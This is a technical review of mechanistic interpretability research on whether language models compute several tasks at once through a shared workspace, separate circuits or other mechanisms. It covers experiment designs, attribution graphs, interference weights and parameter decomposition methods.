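*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains three responses to these claims, which Anthropic invited. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory of a workspace in the brain, objected mainly that an early draft of the paper had not shown contents competing for entry to the workspace in an all-or-nothing way. They proposed presenting ambiguous inputs and asking the model to hold two things in mind at once. Later drafts included the blended country names and the double hidden task, and they now accept that the results point to a system with limited capacity, though they consider it unclear whether its limits resemble human ones.

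They also thought that 25 concepts was too many for a bottleneck, since most estimates of human working memory are three or four items. The word-list experiments largely resolve this objection. A remaining difference is that the brain can keep a thought active through loops of neurons, while a transformer runs through its layers only once per forward pass. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that successive layers, and the text that the model writes and then reads back, may partly replace these loops.

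Their commentary also mentions a preliminary experiment with sequences in which the first word determines the last. For example, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river". With the J-space ablated, the model could still complete the pair when the two words were adjacent, but it did worse when other words came between them. If this result is confirmed, keeping information across a gap also depends on the workspace.

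Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, in the same collection, ask whether the J-space is a single system. The lens selects directions by their influence on later output, so their strong effects elsewhere in the network are not very surprising. Some directions could serve arithmetic and others creative writing, through unrelated mechanisms that never compete. The double-task results give mixed evidence on this. The fruit and farm-animal tasks behaved almost as if they were independent, but the fruit and arithmetic tasks did not.

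Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, is convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results. A model that answers a two-step question in one pass has to store the first result somewhere, and if many circuits produce and use a concept, sharing one direction for it is efficient. Nanda adds that a concept that only one circuit produces and only one other uses may never get a shared direction, which would explain why a practised routine can bypass the workspace.

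Nanda also considers a simpler explanation of the swaps. A model might get "Paris" by adding a general direction for French things to one for capital cities, without computing "France" as a separate step. Swapping "France" would then succeed only because its direction resembles that of "Paris", and swapping either word should work at the same depth. In Claude, swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, so he thinks this explanation is unlikely.

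Nanda replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba, which makes it less likely that the workspace is unique to Claude. The results differed from the original on some prompts, where changing the intermediate concept and changing the answer worked about equally well. Nanda is less sure of the finer claims about the workspace's structure and suspects that some may not hold in other models.

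The lens is approximate. It has one direction per token, so it can name only single-token concepts. For a question whose hidden step was photosynthesis, it showed only the fragment "phot". The researchers built an alternative that averages activations from passages where a chosen word is about to appear. They used it to replace "Tchaikovsky" with "Beethoven", which changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. The J-lens directions for fragments of the names could not do this. The alternative needs a list of words chosen in advance and sometimes shows the final answer too early. Nanda warns that such imprecision matters more for interventions than for reading, because an ablation may remove only part of a concept. Some tasks that the model could still do after the ablation may therefore have used parts of the workspace that the ablation missed.

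The lens is also subject to the binding problem. If a model worked out 3² − 2 and 4 + 5 in the same pass, the list would not show which calculation "nine" belonged to.

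## Experiments that would tell the mechanisms apart

Several mechanisms can produce the same correct answers to two tasks, so the answers alone rarely show which mechanism a model uses. The mechanisms should respond differently when an experimenter adds a task, disables part of the network or changes one value inside it. The table gives the predictions for a model that does tasks A and B in one forward pass.

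| Mechanism | Do B as well as A | Disable A's parts | Change a value in A | Keep adding tasks | Layers where results appear | Block earlier positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate circuits | Almost no loss | Only A suffers | B's answer stays | Almost no cost | Same as for each task alone | Little effect once the inputs have arrived |
| Blended task vector | Answers split the probability | Both suffer | No separate value to change | Each share shrinks and small ones vanish | Together | Little effect once the blend has formed |
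| Near-orthogonal channels | Small loss, larger for similar tasks | Removing neurons hurts both, removing directions hurts A | B's answer barely moves | Noise grows gradually | Same as for each task alone | Little effect once the inputs have arrived |
| Shared early stages | Little loss | Early parts hurt both, late parts hurt A | Early values change both answers, late ones only A's | Cheap if the new tasks use the same early result | Shared result first | Little effect once the inputs have arrived |
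| Taking turns across layers | Loss when the steps outnumber the layers | Depends on the layer | Works only during A's turn | Sharp limit | One after the other | Little effect once the inputs have arrived |
| Spread over token positions | Little loss | Disabling A's positions hurts A | Works at A's positions | Limit depends on the number of positions | Any | A fails without its positions |
| Small workspace | Loss if both tasks need it | Emptying it hurts every task that needs it | Every task that reads the value changes | Sharp limit after a few ideas | Middle layers | Little effect once the inputs have arrived |

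These are predictions for pure cases. A model that combines mechanisms would give a mixed pattern, and no single column separates all seven rows.

### Comparing one task with two

A fall in accuracy when a model does two tasks could simply mean that each task is hard. To measure interference, an experimenter needs four conditions, with each task either present or absent. Suppose a model must immediately give the atomic number of tungsten (74) plus that of carbon (6). Replacing an element's name with its number removes that lookup but leaves the final addition in place. These accuracies are invented:

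| Question | Lookups needed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 74 + 6 | None | 98% |
| Tungsten + 6 | A | 80% |
| 74 + carbon | B | 90% |
| Tungsten + carbon | A and B | 66% |

If the lookups fail independently, the expected accuracy for both is

$$\frac{p_A\,p_B}{p_0} = \frac{0.80 \times 0.90}{0.98} \approx 0.73$$

Dividing by $p_0$, the accuracy without lookups, avoids counting addition errors twice. The model got 66%, so interference lowered its accuracy by about 7 percentage points.

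However, failures on the two tasks may not be independent. If the model tends to fail both tasks on the same prompts, the true expectation is above 73% and the formula underestimates the interference. On easy tasks, the probability of the correct answer is a more sensitive measure than accuracy.

How the experimenter removes a task also matters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often worked on an expression in its prompt even when told not to. An instruction to ignore task B may therefore leave B running, so giving the model B's result is safer.

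### Disabling each task in turn

If ablating some attention heads ruins task A and spares task B, A may just be more fragile. A double dissociation, in which one ablation hurts A much more than B and another does the reverse, rules this out. Feucht and colleagues found this pattern for copying tokens and copying words. To test simultaneous computation, the experimenter should ablate the heads while the model is doing both tasks, since parts that look separate on single-task prompts might still interfere with each other when both tasks run.

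Each ablation should be compared with ablating an equal number of random parts of the same size. Li and Subramani used such a control and found that the components shared by most circuits mattered more than random ones. The shared components are therefore important, but not specific to any task.

The experimenter also has to use separate prompts to find A's parts and B's parts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit extracted from a mixture of two tasks can combine both mechanisms and still reproduce the model's behaviour about as well as a separate circuit for each task.

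The choice of what to cut separates two rows of the table. If the tasks share neurons but use different directions, ablating the neurons should hurt both, while removing A's direction $u$ from the activations should spare B. The cost to B follows from the angle $\theta$ between $u$ and B's direction $v$. After the removal, a readout along $v$ returns

$$b\,(1 - \cos^2\theta)$$

instead of B's original strength $b$. At 60 degrees B loses a quarter of its signal. At 89 degrees, typical for random directions in 4,096 dimensions, it loses about 0.03%.

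The result of an ablation experiment can depend on the method of ablation. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) compared setting neurons to zero with resampling, which replaces their activity with activity from another input. The two methods gave completely different results for the same neurons. A neuron may never be zero in normal use, in which case the damage comes from the unusual value rather than from the missing information. A dissociation that appears under only one method is therefore weak evidence.

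### Changing one value and leaving the other

Patching can show whether the model uses a particular intermediate result. Adding two atomic numbers is a convenient test because the answer is a single number that shows what the patch did. For example, the original question could be tungsten plus carbon, and the patch could come from rhenium (75) plus oxygen (8). The experimenter tries to transfer only the first element's number.

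| Answer after the patch | What changed |
|---|---|
| 80 | Neither number |
| 81 | The first number only, as intended |
| 82 | The second number only |
| 83 | Both numbers |

The source has to differ in both elements. If it were rhenium plus carbon, the answer would be 81 even if the patch had carried over everything in the residual stream, so that answer would not be evidence of independence. The reverse patch, which should give 82, is also needed.

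Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example of good controls in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an eight-layer transformer on artificial facts and on questions that combine two of them, so that the model has to find an intermediate entity before the answer. They then replaced the representation of that entity with a representation of the same entity from a different fact. As training went on, the model answered correctly more often after this swap. Random noise in the same place lowered its accuracy, so the model depended on what was there. They also removed information about the original answer from the last part of the question, so that the model could use only the replacement.

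Earlier experiments studied one chain of facts at a time. Putting two chains into one prompt and changing one entity would extend their method to simultaneous computation. In the test where Claude calculated while copying, replacing "nine" with "ten" should change "seven" to "eight" and leave the copied sentence unchanged.

A patch can leave B unchanged simply because the model finished B in an earlier layer. Repeating the patch at every layer, in both directions, guards against this.

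### Adding tasks until accuracy falls

If the tasks share a workspace with room for two ideas, the network should handle two tasks and fail at three. If they use near-orthogonal channels, each added task should increase the noise. If they use fully separate circuits, adding tasks should barely reduce performance. The first two patterns can be hard to tell apart because measuring accuracy can make a gradual increase in noise look like a sharp limit.

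The earlier estimate of interference shows how. Suppose that each of $K$ tasks keeps 20 features active in 4,096 dimensions. The typical error in a readout is then

$$\sigma \approx \sqrt{\frac{20K}{4096}}$$

Suppose also that a task succeeds only if all 20 of its features read above 0.5, when the correct value is 1.

| Tasks at once | Typical error in a readout | Success rate for each task |
|---|---|---|
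| 1 | 0.07 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.16 | 99% |
| 10 | 0.22 | 79% |
| 20 | 0.31 | 32% |
| 50 | 0.49 | 3% |

The error grows smoothly, but the success rate stays near 100% and then collapses. An experimenter who saw only the last column could easily conclude that the model had about ten slots. Measuring the strength of the readouts, or at least the probabilities of the answers, avoids this mistake.

Running out of layers would also cause a sudden fall. Making a single task longer, instead of adding another, would test for this. Suppose the longest single chain the model can do has six steps. If it can do two three-step chains but not two four-step chains, only the total number of steps seems to matter, so it may be doing the chains one after the other. If it can do two six-step chains but not three two-step chains, the limit is on the number of tasks.

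Every prompt should contain the same number of items, because longer prompts are harder for reasons besides the number of computations. The prompt should give the results for any items the model doesn't need to work out. The tasks should also vary in similarity, since overlapping directions and faulty binding should both hurt performance more when the model computes two sums than when it computes a sum and finds a rhyme.

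### Finding out when each result appears

If a model does two tasks, A and B, one after the other, the second task's result should appear at a later layer than when the model does that task alone. To test this, the experimenter runs each task alone and then both together, using the logit lens or a probe at every layer to find where each result becomes readable. If B's result appears at layer 15 alone but at layer 24 when the model also does A, the model may be doing B after A. If it appears at layer 15 in both cases, the tasks probably overlap in time.

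Zhang and colleagues used the logit lens this way on their two-fact questions. The intermediate entity was strong in the readout by layer 5 of 8, and the final answer rose only after that. This order is expected when the second step of a computation needs the result of the first. If two independent tasks showed the same order, it would suggest that the network works on them in turn.

Averaging over prompts can hide the order in which the model does two tasks. If it does A first on half of the prompts and B first on the other half, the average curves for A and B will overlap and the tasks will seem simultaneous, so the curves have to be compared prompt by prompt. The model may also compute a result before the layer where the lens can first read it, in a form the lens misses. Patching helps find when A is computed, because a patch to A's input stops affecting A's result once the model has used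 that input.

### Cutting off earlier positions

Two results at the last token, A and B, may have come from different earlier tokens. To test this, an experimenter blocks attention from the last position to chosen earlier ones by setting those attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax. The blocked positions then get zero weight, and the remaining weights grow to sum to one. If A fails when the last position cannot attend to one group of positions, and B fails when it cannot attend to another, the model may have computed them at different positions.

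But blocking can also make the model fail by hiding the question, which the last position has to read from other positions. Starting the block at successively later layers makes the result easier to interpret, because the last position can read the inputs before the block begins. Blocking the same number of irrelevant positions shows how much of the damage comes from putting the network in an unusual state.

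A better design keeps the model from starting either lookup before the last position. The prompt could define two tables and end with a single letter that the model must look up in both. Earlier positions have no access to that letter, so computation there could help only by preparing answers for every letter. If the model still gets both results, it did at least the lookups at the last position, which is the hardest case to explain.

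### One problem against two in GPT-3.5

An early experiment directly tested whether a model could do more computation in one token position by working in parallel. The researchers fine-tuned a January 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to answer three types of problem with a single number. They compared how many steps the model could complete in one problem with the total it could complete across two.

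In one problem, the prompt defined a function $f$ that rearranged the numbers from 1 to 30, and the model had to apply it repeatedly, as in $f(f(f(3)))$. The model could apply it up to about six times, but accuracy fell as the number of applications grew. In a version with two functions, the model had to compute sums such as $f(f(x)) + g(g(y))$, and the researchers made the problem easier by using only six numbers. The model was almost perfect at applying each function once, but it never learned to apply each one twice.

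Arithmetic gave a similar result. The model could carry out one chain of five alternating additions and multiplications. When it had to work through two chains and add their results, it managed three operations in one chain and one in the other, which with the final addition again makes five. On sequences where each number depends on the previous two, it did worse with two problems than with one. The researchers found no evidence of parallel reasoning.

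The two-by-two design shows why this is weak evidence of a limit. The model also failed on $f(f(x)) + y$, which has only one function to apply, but it did better than guessing on $x + g(g(y))$ and even on $f(x) + g(g(y))$. Doing two things at once therefore can't be the only cause of its failure on the double problem. Something about the order of the functions or the final addition was already causing trouble. OpenAI also didn't disclose how much of the model its fine-tuning service changed, and DataMUX had shown that a network with heavier training can process many inputs in one pass.

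Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures what models much stronger than GPT-3.5, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, can do without writing out their reasoning. Using 43 benchmarks, it estimates how long a person typically needs for tasks that a model gets right half the time. This is a good measure of how much a model can do before it answers, but it doesn't separate long chains of steps from parallel work, or work at the last position from work done while reading the prompt. Repeating the GPT-3.5 experiment on such a model would require all four conditions, with tasks of different kinds as well as tasks of the same kind.

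### Attribution graphs

All six tests are easier if the experimenter knows where to intervene. One source of candidates is an attribution graph, the kind of map that revealed Claude's two addition paths. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to build one:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a network of sparsely active features that imitates the model's MLPs. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
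2. Run the model on a prompt, keep its attention patterns fixed, and add a correction for whatever the transcoder gets wrong.
3. Draw an edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ with strength $a_s w_{s\to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight between them. The edges into a feature add up to its input.
4. Remove the features and edges that matter least to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and about 80% of the explained behaviour.

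The graph is a hypothesis about the model, because the transcoder could reach the same output by a different computation from the model's. Without corrections, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the model on about half of the test prompts. The graphs do predict the effects of interventions fairly well. The estimated influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature.

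For simultaneous tasks, a graph could show whether the paths of A and B share features, but not whether they share neurons. The transcoder has far more features than the model has neurons, so it can give each task its own features even when the model uses the same neurons for both. Separate circuits and near-orthogonal channels could therefore produce identical graphs, and telling them apart would require ablating the original neurons.

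Graphs also don't reliably show whether computations happen one after another. One cross-layer feature can stand for a series of similar features in successive layers, which makes a graph shorter and easier to read but hides the layer in which each step happens. For a prompt about Copenhagen, Ameisen and colleagues found that features for the city and for Denmark reinforced each other over several layers in a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer. The graph made with a cross-layer transcoder did not show this.

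Small changes in wording can alter the features as well. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 most active features before and after. Of all the features in either list, the average share found in both ranged from 0.37 to 0.79 across five models. Some of the difference reflects a real change in the model's computation, since the synonym also changed GPT-2's next-token prediction in about a fifth of cases. Still, a path that appears for only one wording is a doubtful target for an experiment.

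### Weights that connect unrelated features

An attribution graph describes a model's computation on one prompt. A map of all the weights between features would be more useful for predicting which tasks can run together, but many of those weights are interference weights, which are by-products of superposition.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, explain them with the small network that compresses features and restores them. The effective weights between its inputs and outputs are $U = W^\top W$. In the earlier case where two features share one number, $h = f_1 - f_2$, this gives

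$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The weights of 1 restore each feature, as intended, but the weights of −1 are just as large and connect unrelated features. In a more realistic toy model, the two kinds of weight also overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, by Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), found interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer. To complete ACETYLCHOLINE, the model has to predict "E" after "IN", but the largest direct weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight only harms the model's predictions, but other parts of the network outweigh it.

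The researchers scored each weight by how much it changed the output and by whether removing it raised or lowered the loss. Deleting the 70% of weights with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01 nats. But the map had expanded 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights, so tens of millions remained. In a random sample, nearly half the weights lowered the loss on average. Filtering made the map cleaner but still left too many weights to read.

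Ameisen and colleagues handle the problem by rescaling the weight $V_{ij}$ between features $i$ and $j$ according to how often the two are active together:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

Weights between features that never occur together drop to zero. This makes sense for explaining normal behaviour, but it discards the interference weights needed to predict what happens when a model does two tasks it has rarely combined. An experimenter could use the discarded weights to choose pairs of tasks that ought to interfere, then check with the two-by-two design whether they do.

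### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition looks for circuits in the weights themselves, without a substitute network. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. It trains the components so that each is simple and only a few are needed for any one input. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), APD keeps a fixed number of the most influential components for each batch of inputs. Nobody knows the right number for a real model. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) also reports that APD found the true mechanisms of toy networks only under a narrow range of settings.

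That paper's method, SPD, learns which parts each input needs. It breaks each weight matrix into rank-one pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each piece reads along one direction, $v_c$, and writes along another, $u_c$. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so in principle the method can separate circuits that share neurons. To check that pieces are unnecessary for an input, SPD scales them down by random amounts and measures whether the output changes.

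Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, made the check harder to pass with VPD, a method that also searches for the combination of ablations that does the most damage. The search matters because two pieces can cancel each other out, so that removing both changes nothing even though the network relies on each to balance the other.

Applying VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters yielded about 10,000 active pieces, with an average of 205 needed at each token. Many had a recognisable role, and those in the attention layers typically spanned several heads. An experimenter could list the pieces needed for task A, for task B and for both together. If the list for both is just the first two combined, the model is probably running both computations. If most of the pieces on it are new, the model may have a special routine for the combination.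 Comparing the neurons used by each task's pieces would then help distinguish dedicated circuits from shared ones.

So far the lists are only approximate. Running the model with only the needed pieces raised its loss from 2.71 to about 2.94–3.02, roughly what the original model had reached after 8–12% of its training. The output held up moderately well against 20 steps of the worst-case search but was unrecognisable after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should survive every such attack, because the search can add up small amounts of interference from many idle circuits.

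A more worrying failure for this topic concerns circuits that share neurons. Suppose two circuits write along the same direction $u$ but read along $v_1$ and $v_2$. Their weights add up to

$$u v_1^\top + u v_2^\top = u\,(v_1 + v_2)^\top$$

which is a single rank-one piece. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a toy network with 64 circuits in layers of 21 neurons, where groups of eight merge in this way. Asking for as few pieces as possible gives the method no reason to separate them. VPD therefore adds a penalty for pieces that many inputs need, but some pieces in the language model still seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether their input was positive or negative. The method for grouping pieces into larger circuits also considers only pieces that are needed at the same token, so it would miss a computation spread over several positions. And the models are still small: Shi and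 colleagues point out that the demonstrations reach about 100 million parameters, at least ten times fewer than the open models researchers usually study.

### When several explanations fit

More than one circuit may pass the same tests. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying text from five Pythia models, using common words for some and rare words for others. Although the circuits looked different, the models did not appear to use a separate mechanism for rare words. Connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and swapping internal activations between the two made no difference. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance.

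The apparent specialisation came from the search, which removes connections one by one and has to choose between several that could do the same job. So different-looking circuits for A and B don't show that the tasks run separately. To show that, each circuit must fail on the other task. Makou and colleagues also warn against keeping all of a component's outgoing connections when testing a circuit. Doing so raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only those the search selected.

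Other work finds more important differences. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in how to analyse the same behaviour, and the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the example prompts with equivalent ones can change a circuit substantially. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and rarer when it was high. Mixed prompts, where several answers share the probability, may therefore be among the least likely to yield a unique circuit.

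The result can also depend on the cut-off for success. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) measured how many hidden units one must swap to control a small network's output at least 90% of the time. The number fell from four to three between two points in training, while the network's accuracy hardly changed.

Claims about shared neurons have the same weakness. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) shows that a layer much narrower than its number of features is compatible with several mechanisms, so counting neurons and features does little to show which one is at work. The paper also recommends that researchers state which kind of error they measured. A layer that computes a million ANDs and gets one in 100,000 wrong has a tiny average error, but it produces ten wrong values on a typical input. In the argument over the 50-neuron network, Bhagat and colleagues traced a low loss to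 an unintended term in the target, so researchers should check the baseline too.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) formally defines two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. To compare two models without explaining either, Sun and Toneva make variants of each by altering parts outside its circuit. They then test whether a variant's internal representations resemble those of the model it came from more than those of the other model. The score is 1 if this happens no more often than chance, and 0 if it always happens.

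One test used networks built to check whether ten numbers were a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four of the six methods sorted the numbers and two counted them. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score distinguished the two broad kinds of method. On a task of working out who received something in a sentence, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but 0.13 between the two. This is consistent with earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

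This measure would not settle the question by itself, because it ignores any difference that a linear transformation can remove. Suppose one network stores each task's signals in separate neurons, and another stores the same signals in perpendicular directions across shared neurons. A rotation turns one representation into the other, so the score could be 1 even though ablating neurons would give opposite results.

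Running the tests on networks whose mechanism is known would check the tests more directly. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised word after another. In six of them, ablation confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the circuit search detected the difference. One could build a similar network for each mechanism in the table and run all six tests on each network, to find out which mechanisms the tests can distinguish before trying them on a language model.
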